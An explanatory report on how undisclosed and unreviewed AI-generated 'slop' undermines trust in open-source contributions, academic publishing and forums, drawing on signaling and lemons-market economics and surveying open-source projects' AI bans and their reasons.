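# How undisclosed and unreviewed AI-generated content affects public trust in software, publications and online discussion

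## Why people rely on software and writing they cannot check

Generated material is code, text or images produced wholly or mostly by an AI model, whatever their quality. It now appears almost everywhere people share work with strangers, including proposed software changes, papers sent to journals, newspaper copy and forum replies. The people who share it don't always say where it came from or check it. People disagree about how much undisclosed and unchecked material damages public trust, and about what software projects, journals, newspapers and forums should do. The disagreement stems from people's long-standing reliance on checks by others, since hardly anyone who installs a program or reads a paper has checked it personally.

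### How an open-source project takes in outside work

Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone read, copy and change it. Many of the people who improve a given program have never met. A typical project has an author who started it, maintainers who run it, contributors who have added something to it, and a wider community of people who use it, according to Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers. Maintainers matter most here because they have the authority to accept or reject changes. Most projects have only one maintainer, according to OBS Project's *A maintainer's guide on how to contribute to an open source project*.

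Someone who finds a fault can report it in the project's issue tracker, a public list of problems and suggestions. Someone who wants to fix the fault opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of edits) into another. GitHub is a company that hosts open-source projects. On its site, the contributor usually copies the project, edits the copy and opens the pull request, which shows the maintainer every line added or removed. After automated tests run, the maintainer reads the change, a step called code review, comments on particular lines and perhaps asks for corrections. If the maintainer accepts the change, they merge it into the project. Otherwise they close the request or never answer it. *Open Source Guides* warns newcomers that they may get no reply, because every contribution, however small, needs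 somebody's review, and many projects receive more requests than they have people to handle.

People usually report security flaws privately, because a public report would show attackers what to exploit before a fix exists. Some projects also pay for these reports through a bug bounty programme. Only someone who knows the code well can judge whether a report describes a real danger, so very few people do this work. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, seven people do it, according to LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026).

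After the merge, the change goes out to users, who install it without reading it. *Our Software Dependency Problem* (Russ Cox, 2019) describes how widespread this is among programmers, who build new software out of packages, ready-made pieces of other people's code. A tool called a dependency manager fetches each package and every other package it depends on, directly or indirectly. In January 2019, the dependency manager for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, offered more than 750,000 packages. One contained a single short function for handling special characters in text. Almost a thousand other packages listed it by name, but about 225,000, or 30 percent of the collection, relied on it at least indirectly. Nearly all the developers of those packages had never chosen it, and many had probably never heard of it.

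Cox, who worked on such systems at Google, also wrote, "We are trusting more code with less justification for doing so." He describes how companies once bought software from suppliers they knew, often with a support contract and some legal recourse. Free software came without the contract, but well-known projects built reputations over years, which gave users much of the same assurance. Tiny packages from unknown authors had neither a contract nor a reputation behind them.

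Code can be public without anyone inspecting it. In November 2018, programmers discovered that a package called event-stream had for two and a half months contained hidden code for stealing Bitcoin. Cox recounts in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that in March 2024 a developer named Andres Freund noticed that the remote-login program on his machine was using more processing power than normal. He traced the extra usage to a back door that somebody had planted in a new version of a compression library, which nobody had assigned him to inspect.

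### How writing reaches its readers

Academic journals have the most formal procedure for checking work. An editor sends the manuscript out for peer review. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, describes this as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. These reviewers advise the editor, who decides whether to publish. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiment or see it done, so they too depend on the authors having described it honestly.

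A preprint server publishes papers before peer review, or without it, after a much lighter check, called moderation, on whether they belong there. At arXiv, which scientists use to circulate new research quickly, hundreds of volunteer experts do this work. According to the server's own description, *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator who finds a submission acceptable does nothing, and the paper goes up. SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, aims to post papers within three days. Its *Moderation Policy* says that moderators do not evaluate papers thoroughly, though they do reject those that fall below a minimal standard of information.

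A newspaper editor questions the reporter's copy, may ask who the sources are, and prints a correction if the story turns out to be wrong. Readers cannot do any of this themselves. Moderated forums have fewer checks. Posts generally appear at once and volunteers later remove those that break the rules, but nobody vouches for an answer about a leaking boiler. Readers judge it by the replies and by what they remember of the person who wrote it.

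These checks differ so much in strictness that "reviewed" and "moderated" should not be used interchangeably. A reader who mistakes a preprint for a peer-reviewed paper is relying on a review that never happened.

### What people trust, and when trusting less is right

As the philosopher Onora O'Neill put it in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." People rely on trust for what they cannot verify. Their trust is also more selective than surveys suggest. O'Neill said she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack.

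People who rely on shared work can trust the work itself, the author, or the institution that passed it on, such as a project, journal, newspaper or forum. Trust in the work is a belief that the code runs properly or the claims are true, while trust in the author is a belief that they are competent and honest. A user who installs a stranger's bug fix usually knows nothing about the fix or the stranger and is trusting the maintainers who merged it. A scholar may instead trust the author, and read a paper in a weak journal because its author has been reliable before.

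In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why inspecting the work cannot always replace trust in people. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so that it added a secret password whenever it processed the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new compiler built from it. He then deleted both changes from the source. Every compiler built from that source with the altered compiler still added the password, so reading the source would not have protected users. Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

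Most people judge authors by indirect signs. One of these signs was visible effort, which GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes as a natural, if imperfect, filter on contributions.

A fault can make people doubt more than the work that contains it. If a published article includes an invented reference, readers who learn that the author never looked it up may start to doubt the author's other articles, and some will ask how the journal let the reference through.

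Not every drop in trust is damage. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said the sensible aim is more trust in the trustworthy, rather than more trust in general. She gave the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. Readers are right to trust material less if it has got worse, but if they come to doubt work that is as sound as ever, they give up something useful and its author goes unheard.

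A fall in trust can be an accurate adjustment overall and still be a loss for people whose work is good. Suppose that forty of every hundred security reports from strangers used to be genuine, and now only ten are. A maintainer who reads the next report with more suspicion is judging the odds correctly. But the ten people who found real flaws also face that suspicion, through no fault of their own, and the flaws they found may stay unfixed for longer.

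Trust is also hard to measure. O'Neill noticed that people tell pollsters they distrust institutions they still rely on, and she gave more weight to what they do. But she added that behaviour is poor evidence of trust when people cannot opt out, which is often the case with software. A programmer whose product depends on an unknown package six layers down will probably keep installing it, and this is little evidence that they either trust or distrust it.

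### Slop, disclosure and review

People usually insult bad AI-generated material by calling it "slop". In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) modelled the term's usage on "spam" and applied it to material that someone generates mindlessly and pushes on people who never asked for it. Willison is an enthusiastic user of AI models and said that not everything they produce is slop. He objected to sharing output that nobody had reviewed, which he called rude. In *40 posts tagged "slop"*, he shortened the definition to content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed".

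Other definitions of slop emphasize different features. Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) also describes the content as unrequested, and adds low quality and frequent errors. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) leaves out whether anyone requested the content and mentions quantity. *AI_POLICY.md*, by the open-source maintainer Will McGugan (2026), identifies slop by how little the human operator had to do with it. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any strict boundary exists and offer three typical features instead: superficial competence with little substance, far less effort than the same thing would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. Even the link to AI is not strict, since people can perceive human-written text as slop (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, 2025).

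A workable definition of AI slop, based on the common core of the term's uses, is low-quality generated material that someone shares with little human effort or checking. This excludes a generated bug fix that its sender has understood, tested and corrected. Many people use the word more broadly. Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026) records "slop" as shorthand for anything made with AI. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes Reddit users who apply it to images purely because they are AI-generated, and creators who resent the label for work that took them real labour. Two people can therefore agree that a project should keep out slop but have quite different rules in mind.

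The word also doesn't imply concealment. Using AI to generate a text, hiding that fact and leaving the text unchecked are separate things, and any of them can happen with a text that has no other faults. Disclosure means that the person sharing the work says that AI was used, and how. Review means that a competent person checks the work before others are asked to rely on it. Work can have both disclosure and review, only disclosure, only review, or neither, and all four situations are ordinary.

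| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed** | A programmer says that an AI model wrote a bug fix, and has read every line and run the tests. | A shop posts an automatic translation of its returns policy with a note that nobody has checked it. |
| **Not disclosed** | An employee has a chatbot draft a memo, checks the figures against the accounts, and sends it without mentioning the chatbot. | A forum member pastes in a chatbot's advice on a leaking boiler as if from experience, without checking it. |

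From here on, this report covers the bottom right-hand cell, where AI-generated content is neither disclosed nor reviewed. The shop's customers at least have a warning, and the employee's colleagues have correct figures, even if some of them would have liked to know about the chatbot. The person with the boiler has neither a warning nor the protection of a review.

Pull requests complicate the grid slightly because they add a maintainer's review after the contributor's. If a contributor sends unchecked code and the maintainer catches the mistake, users aren't harmed, but the maintainer has done the contributor's checking as well. Open Source Guides says contributors should verify the output of any AI tool and remain responsible for the result.

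There are four main views on how to handle AI-generated material. Some people would refuse it outright, whatever its quality. Others would accept it if the sender declares it, so that readers and reviewers know what they are reading. A third group holds that the choice of tool is the submitter's business, and that the submitter should answer for the work while reviewers judge it on its merits. Advocates of gating would limit who may submit, or how much, based on identity, past record or the endorsement of someone the project already trusts. A project's or publication's written rules on AI, called its AI policy, can combine these approaches. For example, McGugan's policy accepts generated pull requests only if they name the AI agent used and link to a solution he has already approved.

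## How cheap generated material lowers trust in the work around it

Generated material can lower trust even in people who use none of it in their own work. AI has made it very easy to produce a plausible bug fix, paper or report, but checking whether it is sound still takes somebody's time. Polish used to suggest care, because careless people seldom made the effort or lacked the skill. Now they can produce polished work with almost no effort, so reviewers learn less from polish and expect less of any sender they don't know. Careful newcomers then go unread, and some leave. Economists had worked out most of this reasoning by the 1970s, using job applicants and used cars as examples.

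### The cost of producing work and the cost of checking it

Maintainers of Kyverno, an open-source tool for enforcing rules on computer systems, once saw 20 pull requests open in 15 minutes, according to CNCF, a foundation that supports such projects. They couldn't judge the requests' quality from the list alone. A maintainer has to read each change, understand it, consider its security and decide whether they can maintain it for years, and often a second person has to do the same. If each review took half an hour, one person would need ten hours to get through all 20.

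*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News threads in which software developers discussed AI slop. One team described receiving 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. The researchers found the threads by searching for the phrase "ai slop", so many of the posts come from people with a complaint, and they can't show how common the problem is. The posts do help explain why reviewing takes so long. One reviewer felt like the first human to look at the code. Contributors who test a patch usually remove some of its faults before submitting it, so an untested patch leaves more for the reviewer to find.

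Faulty work also takes longer to reject when it looks good. A reviewer can reject a patch within a minute if it doesn't compile, but has to read it closely if it compiles and has tidy comments. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blogger's complaint that rejecting such submissions takes longer than writing the code would. The title compares the flood of submissions to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can answer.

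### Why polish used to mean something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how employers can learn anything from an applicant's education if they can't observe ability before hiring. In its example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it take *y* units of effort for less able workers and only *y*/2 for able ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a set level, *y\**, and 1 to everybody else.

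Suppose the level is 1.5. A less able worker who reached it would earn 2 and spend 1.5, leaving 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without the education. An able worker would spend only 0.75 and keep 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the able workers therefore get the education, and the employer's belief about it turns out to be correct. Any level between 1 and 2 has this effect.

This result depends on what Spence called a critical assumption, that the signal is harder for less capable people to acquire. Otherwise everybody will invest in it equally and employers will learn nothing from it. People can also send a signal without intending to. A programmer who knows a project well might write a tidy, tested fix in an afternoon that would take a stranger a week, and maintainers could infer something about the programmer from the tidiness even if the programmer was only trying to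 fix a bug.

If everyone's costs in Spence's example fell by nine-tenths, reaching an education level of 1.5 would cost the less able only 0.15, so they would all do it. An employer who still paid 2 for that level would soon learn that it no longer identified the more able. The employer could respond by requiring more education. Any level between 10 and 20 would separate the groups again, because education would still cost the less able twice as much. If AI also removed the difference in costs, no level would separate them.

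*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reaches a similar result in a much fuller model, in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. As long as workers can't sell output, their submissions still reveal who is able. But when less able workers buy AI output, the most able must submit more to stand out, and unless AI is very cheap, they work harder than they did before AI existed. If workers can sell output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work.

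Raising standards for submissions is a poor solution when someone has to check all the work that meets them. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal whose editor can see how ambitious a paper is, but not how good its author is. While ambitious papers are hard to produce, weaker researchers are deterred from imitating stronger ones. As these papers get easier to produce, the editor has to demand more ambition to tell the two groups apart, and reviewers have to check the extra material. Eventually this would take more reviewing time than any journal has, and the editor must treat some strong and weak researchers alike. An open-source maintainer who asked for longer explanations and more tests as proof of care would have the same problem.

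### What happened to written signals after AI

The best evidence that AI weakens such signals comes from hiring. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. The study used an AI model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to estimate how long the worker spent on the proposal.

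Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better to the job and were more likely to finish it. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. After AI writing tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for a well-tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

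Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market with no written signal at all. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Total gains from trade fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing, so the harm fell mainly on high-ability workers. These are estimates from a model that removes the signal entirely, and the real market may have kept some of it.

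*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the same platform around the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell for letters written with and without the tool, since employers couldn't tell them apart. This is nearly direct evidence that generated material lowers the value of the work around it, although some of the letters written without the tool probably came from ChatGPT. The drop was larger among experienced employers, who may have been quicker to notice that good letters had become common.

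*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used software to estimate which of 2.1 million scientific preprints had AI-assisted abstracts. Papers in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI assistance, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Detectors make mistakes, publication is a rough measure of merit, and the data end in June 2024, before today's much stronger models. The study also can't establish that AI caused the reversal. Still, much of the AI-assisted work from those years would have misled an editor who treated complex prose as a sign of quality.

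### An invented example

How much does a reviewer lose when polish becomes uninformative? The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the steps combine.

A hypothetical project receives 200 submissions from strangers, 100 careful and 100 careless. 90% of the careful submissions and 10% of the careless ones look polished, so a polished submission has a 90% chance of being careful. AI then raises those shares to 95% and 90%, which lowers the chance to 51%. Because careless submissions now take so little effort, people also send four times as many of them. Only a fifth of all submissions are then careful, and the chance falls to 21%.

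Suppose a review takes one hour, a careful submission saves the maintainer four hours of work, and a careless one saves nothing. Reviewing a polished submission then saves time on average only if the chance that it was written carefully is above one in four.

| | Careful and polished | Careless and polished | Chance of care | Hours to read them all | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 | 10 | 90% | 100 | 360 |
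| Polish becomes cheap | 95 | 90 | 51% | 185 | 380 |
| Careless work quadruples, but polish stays hard | 90 | 40 | 69% | 130 | 360 |
| Both changes | 95 | 360 | 21% | 455 | 380 |

Reading submissions is still worthwhile if either change happens alone. A flood of careless work does limited harm if maintainers can set most of it aside at a glance, and losing polish as a sign of care is bearable if half of what arrives is good. When both changes happen, the maintainer spends 455 hours to save 380. A sensible maintainer then stops reading polished work from strangers, including the work of the 95 careful people.

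In Achim's model too, the harm arises because the editor can't observe quality directly. If the editor could, making submissions easier to produce would never reduce the amount of checked knowledge, and might increase it. An honest note that nobody had reviewed a submission would therefore help a great deal. A note that AI was used is less informative, because it covers both careful and careless use. Senders have a reason to leave out either note if they expect it to count against them.

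### When careful people leave

The maintainer's decision changes who submits next. Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* to explain how this can make a market break down. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon" (an American term for a bad car), but buyers don't. Both kinds therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. Average quality drops, buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

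In Akerlof's numerical example, cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and each is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so everyone could gain from trading. But at a price of 1, owners sell only the cars they value below 1, which average 0.5. Those cars are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

Open-source contributors don't sell their patches, so the chance of a fair reading plays the role that price plays in Akerlof's market. Someone who expects nobody to open a fix has less reason to spend a weekend on it, while someone who spent two minutes on a patch loses little by trying again elsewhere. Akerlof counted honest business that never takes place among the costs of dishonesty. Similarly, the harm done by a careless pull request includes the good ones that maintainers no longer read, as well as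 the hour somebody spent on it. Akerlof's buyer discovers a lemon only after paying for it, but maintainers can inspect a patch before they merge it and already know some contributors, so the loss of trust should mostly affect contributors they don't know.

Accounts from projects fit this. Afroz and colleagues collected blog posts, Reddit threads and emails between people who mentor newcomers. One mentor used to enjoy reviewing beginners' first attempts, mistakes included, because they were a genuine effort to learn, but now felt like an unpaid checker of code for robots. Another said patches used to show where a contributor was confused, and complained that AI smooths over those gaps. One group had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Across 294 projects, one-time contributors had their work merged 18% less often in 2025 than earlier trends implied. Maintainers may have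 been turning away good work from strangers, or strangers may have been sending worse work, and merge rates can't separate the two. Maintainers do sometimes act on very little evidence. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) records one explanation that reads "looks AI to me".

Reviewers, like contributors, can leave. In Achim's model, they volunteer more time when they expect it to establish something worthwhile. As weak papers take up more of their attention, they volunteer less time, which further reduces the amount of checked knowledge. This result is theoretical and depends on reviewers being motivated by the value of what they read, but the burned-out mentors in Afroz and colleagues' emails describe much the same experience.

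### Reviewers' attention as a commons

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues that reviewers' time is a commons, a resource that many people share and can exhaust through overuse. This would explain why people keep sending unchecked work even if everybody loses in the end. The argument draws on the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 described herders sharing a pasture. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

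A contributor who sends a generated patch may gain a line on a public profile, or a payment if the project runs a bug bounty, while the reviewer has to spend time checking it. Economists call this kind of burden on someone else an externality. The sender doesn't have to be malicious or knowingly careless, because one extra submission does little harm, but the harm adds up when thousands of people make the same reasonable choice.

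The comparison with an open pasture is imperfect, because maintainers can close pull requests without reading them. But if they close everything from strangers to save time, they lose the contributions they wanted to spend that time on. Baltes and colleagues favor the approach described by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that sustained shared resources for long periods through rules they set and enforced themselves. It is less certain that a software project can do this with contributors who appear once and never return, because Ostrom's principles rely partly on people caring about their standing in the group.

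AI may also reduce the number of people willing to maintain open-source software. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when users ask an AI agent to build software from existing packages instead of choosing the packages themselves. These users don't read the documentation, report bugs or learn the maintainer's name, and many maintainers earn money or reputation from people who do. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though more people than ever were using Tailwind.

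In the model, AI makes software cheaper to build, which encourages new projects, but it also reduces the rewards for sharing them. If maintainers earn only from direct contact with users, the lost rewards outweigh the savings, and the public ends up with fewer and worse packages. The result reverses if only professional developers use AI and end users still deal with projects directly. A flawless AI agent would cause the same decline, so better models wouldn't solve the problem. The effect on trust is indirect, because fewer maintainers means fewer people checking what everyone installs.

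### Where the argument could fail

The invented example assumed that careless submissions are worthless, and its result depends on that assumption. Suppose a tenth of the 360 careless but polished submissions were sound because the AI model had got them right. Reading everything would then save 524 hours for 455 hours of work, and a sensible maintainer would start reading strangers' submissions again. Just over 5% would be enough. AI models have improved quickly, and Baltes and colleagues cite Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, who said in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared. Accurate reports still arrived in large numbers, though. Better generated work therefore weakens the case for distrust much more than it reduces the workload, because a maintainer with 100 free hours can't do 455 hours of reading, even if all of it is worthwhile.

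It is also uncertain whether AI lowers the share of good submissions at all. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) points out that the tools that make papers harder to screen can also help researchers finish sound projects they lacked the skill to complete. It treats which effect is larger as an empirical question. The fall to one-fifth in the example is therefore an assumption, and it might not happen in a project where most of the strangers submitting work use AI well.

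Faster checking would help more directly. If a review took half an hour instead of an hour, reading would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the author took care was above 12.5%, and even in the worst case that chance is 21%. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) shows that readers go back to checking unknown authors if AI reduces the effort of checking papers proportionally faster than the effort of writing them.

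A computer can already easily confirm that a test for a bug fails on the old code and passes on the new. Judging whether the change belongs in the project is harder. According to Baltes and colleagues, AI review tools haven't removed that work, because they raise false alarms and miss real faults, so a person has to verify their comments. A tool may also repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) notes that journal reviewers can use AI to produce a plausible report without evaluating the paper. More people might then agree to review papers while fewer actually evaluate them.

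People could judge quality by reputation instead of polish, and to some extent they have. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between employers' replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22% after Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool. They found no change in total hiring or wages over the following months, so the market kept working. Akerlof expected markets to adjust in this way when buyers can't judge quality, and his examples included brand names, guarantees and professional licences.

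Reputation is a cruder guide than it seems, however. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. In Kuhle's model, readers ignore authors with poor reputations, trust those with excellent ones, and check only those in between. In one version, where a false result does twice as much harm as a true one does good, readers might check every author whose papers are right between 20% and 90% of the time when the burden of checking is low. If that burden grows to two and a half times as much because so many papers compete for attention, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%, so readers ignore more unknown authors and trust more famous ones without checking.

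Human reviewers already favor well-known authors. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees judged the same paper under different names. When it carried only the name of a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it carried only the name of a junior co-author. Newcomers therefore struggle to build a reputation, because they need accepted work to do so and their work is more likely to be rejected without one. This especially matters to open-source projects, since most of their future maintainers start out as strangers submitting a small fix.

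## The case for refusing generated material

If polished work no longer shows that a stranger was careful, a project can refuse all generated work, even when it is correct. Several well-known open-source projects do this. Their maintainers want to save reviewers' time, avoid copyright trouble, withhold support from AI companies, and put their effort into people who will learn from it. These reasons justify different bans, and better AI models would weaken some of them much more than others.

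### What the bans cover

Most of the rules concern large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text and code. The Redox OS project, which develops an operating system, "does not accept contributions generated by LLMs", and the immich project, which develops a program for managing photos, asks people not to open pull requests generated with an LLM. The Meilisearch project, which develops a search engine, refuses generated code, documentation and comments, but only from outsiders. The maintainers of stb, a collection of small C libraries, reject even bug reports that AI has analysed. Open Source Says No, an online catalogue of such rules, lists all four as in force, with checks dated between 12 October and 11 November 2026.

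It also lists Servo, a web browser engine, and Zig, a programming language. Servo's ban covers documentation, issues and comments as well as code. Zig's *Code of Conduct* goes further and forbids using an LLM to correct spelling, translate posts or find bugs.

Gentoo, a version of Linux, has one of the older bans on generated material. Its council approved the ban unanimously in April 2024 and may revisit it for any tool that raises no "copyright, ethical and quality concerns" (Górny, 2024). A participant in Debian's *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), a debate among developers of another Linux system, still cited it as a precedent. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes in its guidelines that generated code is "tainted", and developers can add it only with written approval from the core team.

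Two code hosts have applied similar rules to the projects they store. In July 2026, members of Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, voted 358 to 144 to change its terms of use. According to OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026), the new terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI. In September, SourceHut adopted a stricter rule against almost any original content written with AI.

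These cases make bans look more common than they are, because a ban like Zig's or Gentoo's starts a public argument and a request to test generated code before sending it rarely does. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies from popular or well-known projects and found that 42 of them, or 14.9%, forbid AI in code. (They quote Meilisearch as asking only for disclosure, so it may have tightened its rule since.) Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, counted 14 prohibitionist projects among 67, or 20.9%, but they found many of the 67 by following links from one policy to another, which favours rules that people discuss. Most projects have no AI policy. Hora and colleagues found AI policies in only 245 of GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects.

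### Reviewers' time

Servo's maintainers say their ban is partly due to the time it takes to check plausible but untested code, and they also cite security. Even if generated code seems to work, nobody may have thought about how attackers could exploit it, and a browser engine has to withstand hostile web pages.

A ban on all AI-generated code gives up some good patches so that reviewers don't have to search for them among the bad ones. In the original Gentoo proposal, Górny accepted that AI could help a careful person, but said the project couldn't rely on every contributor to know the risks. If contributors obeyed the ban, the remaining submissions would be worth reading again, including those from strangers. A ban also lets a project settle the question once instead of for each patch. Azabani (2025), in *Generative AI in Servo*, opposed even a partial relaxation of Servo's ban, partly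 because reviewers would then have to wonder about every contribution.

These benefits depend on contributors obeying the ban, which maintainers can't reliably check. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, calls enforcement largely symbolic. Codeberg won't spend much effort on scanning projects, and SourceHut relies on an honour system, though it will suspend people who lie about using AI. Azabani concedes that enforcement won't always be easy but wants contributors to declare that they have read the rule, as "a foundation of trust". That might work with honest people, but the AI users who obey are probably also the ones who would have checked their work, so the generated patches that still arrive may be worse on average than they would be without a ban.

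Honest people can be accused of using AI even if they never do. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* describes users who put real effort into analysing a problem and were then accused of using an LLM, while others told their LLMs to hide the signs. Codeberg counts this mistrust among the harms of AI. However, a ban can make a false accusation more damaging. The maintainers of the game engine Fyrox reject any pull request they suspect was generated, and someone who wrote every line may have no way to prove it.

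### Unclear copyright

Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. LLMs learn from large amounts of copyrighted code and sometimes reproduce it, usually without the contributor noticing. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, refuses generated code because its maintainers consider the law so unsettled that they don't see how a contributor could honestly sign the certificate. According to RedMonk, NetBSD also worries about taking in code whose licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, because NetBSD lets people reuse its own code with few conditions.

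Neither disclosure nor review removes this risk. A patch can be correct, tested and openly labelled as generated, and still contain somebody else's code.

The legal risk looks smaller than it once did. In *docs/devel*, Bonzini (2026) proposed relaxing QEMU's ban because projects that accept AI-assisted code have had no serious legal trouble so far. The proposal would allow generated tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, all of which QEMU could easily remove later. The ban would still cover core code unless a maintainer agreed to an exception beforehand. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, doubted that one maintainer should be able to accept that risk. Maintainers can choose to spend their own time on a generated patch, he argued, but a copyright claim would affect the whole project. Open Source Says No still listed QEMU's full ban as of its last check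 in October.

### Objections to the AI industry

Some maintainers would refuse generated code even if it were flawless and legally safe. Servo's policy objects to AI's use of energy and water, the treatment of workers who help build the models, and layoffs that companies justify with AI. SourceHut (2026) also has practical complaints, but says its reasons are mainly political and ethical, and that climate change is its biggest concern. It grants that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results from them, so better models wouldn't resolve its political and ethical objections.

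Codeberg says other people's AI also increases its hardware costs and the load on its servers. A type of disk that cost it €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700, and AI companies overload its servers by running programs that copy every page for training data. Some AI-generated projects with one developer and virtually no users take up as much storage and testing time as its largest community projects.

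A project that refuses generated material may preserve its supporters' trust, though its refusal alone will hardly hurt the AI companies. In 2025, Servo's steering committee voted to relax its ban, then dropped the plan after public objections. Azabani, a co-author of the ban, links to more than a dozen people who said they would stop donating or contributing, or would never start. Górny thought Gentoo's ban was good publicity among users who value an old-fashioned approach to software. People who comment on such decisions may care much more about AI than the average user, so these reactions are weak evidence about users in general.

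A host's ban is harder to defend than a project's, because it also binds maintainers who welcome AI. The programmer Armin Ronacher wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral, and objects that he couldn't say what percentage of his recent projects AI had written. Codeberg's informal guidelines partly address this objection. They exempt projects with an active community or a significant history before LLMs, and Codeberg will probably tolerate small experiments. In practice, it seems to care more about whether someone maintains the software than about the exact share of generated code.

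### Review as a bet on a person

The argument that depends least on the quality of a patch comes from Zig. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind Zig, points out that maintainers could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to help someone else get it right. Zig's maintainers help newcomers anyway, because most of a contributor's value comes later, once that person knows the code and the team trusts them. Cro compares this to poker, in which "you play the person, not the cards".

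A project can gain less from a generated patch than from a newcomer's patch that takes more work, if the sender of the generated patch is less likely to stay. In an invented example, helping a newcomer takes five hours and the patch saves two, so the project loses three hours. If one newcomer in ten stays and eventually saves the project 100 hours, that adds an average of ten hours per newcomer, for a net gain of seven. A generated patch takes one hour to review and also saves two, but only one sender in a hundred stays and saves the project 100 hours, so the average net gain is two hours.

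AI can also hide the mistakes that would show a mentor what to teach, as one mentor in Afroz and colleagues' collection complained. Cro writes that some pull requests to Zig looked fine, and a few of the contributors denied using an LLM but then passed on a model's mistaken replies as their own in the discussion. The reviewer's explanations were going to a model, and the contributor may have learned nothing. Yang and colleagues quote maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool for checking code, who didn't want to end up "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance".

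Generated patches have also disrupted tasks meant for beginners. Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that labelling a task "good first issue" used to attract ambitious young engineers, some of whom became regular contributors, but now attracts a flood of low-quality generated patches within 24 hours. Nazara Project's *Policy on the Use of LLMs* bars AI agents from these tasks but lets beginners ask an LLM to explain a concept before they write the code by hand. Such a rule protects much of what Cro values without a complete ban.

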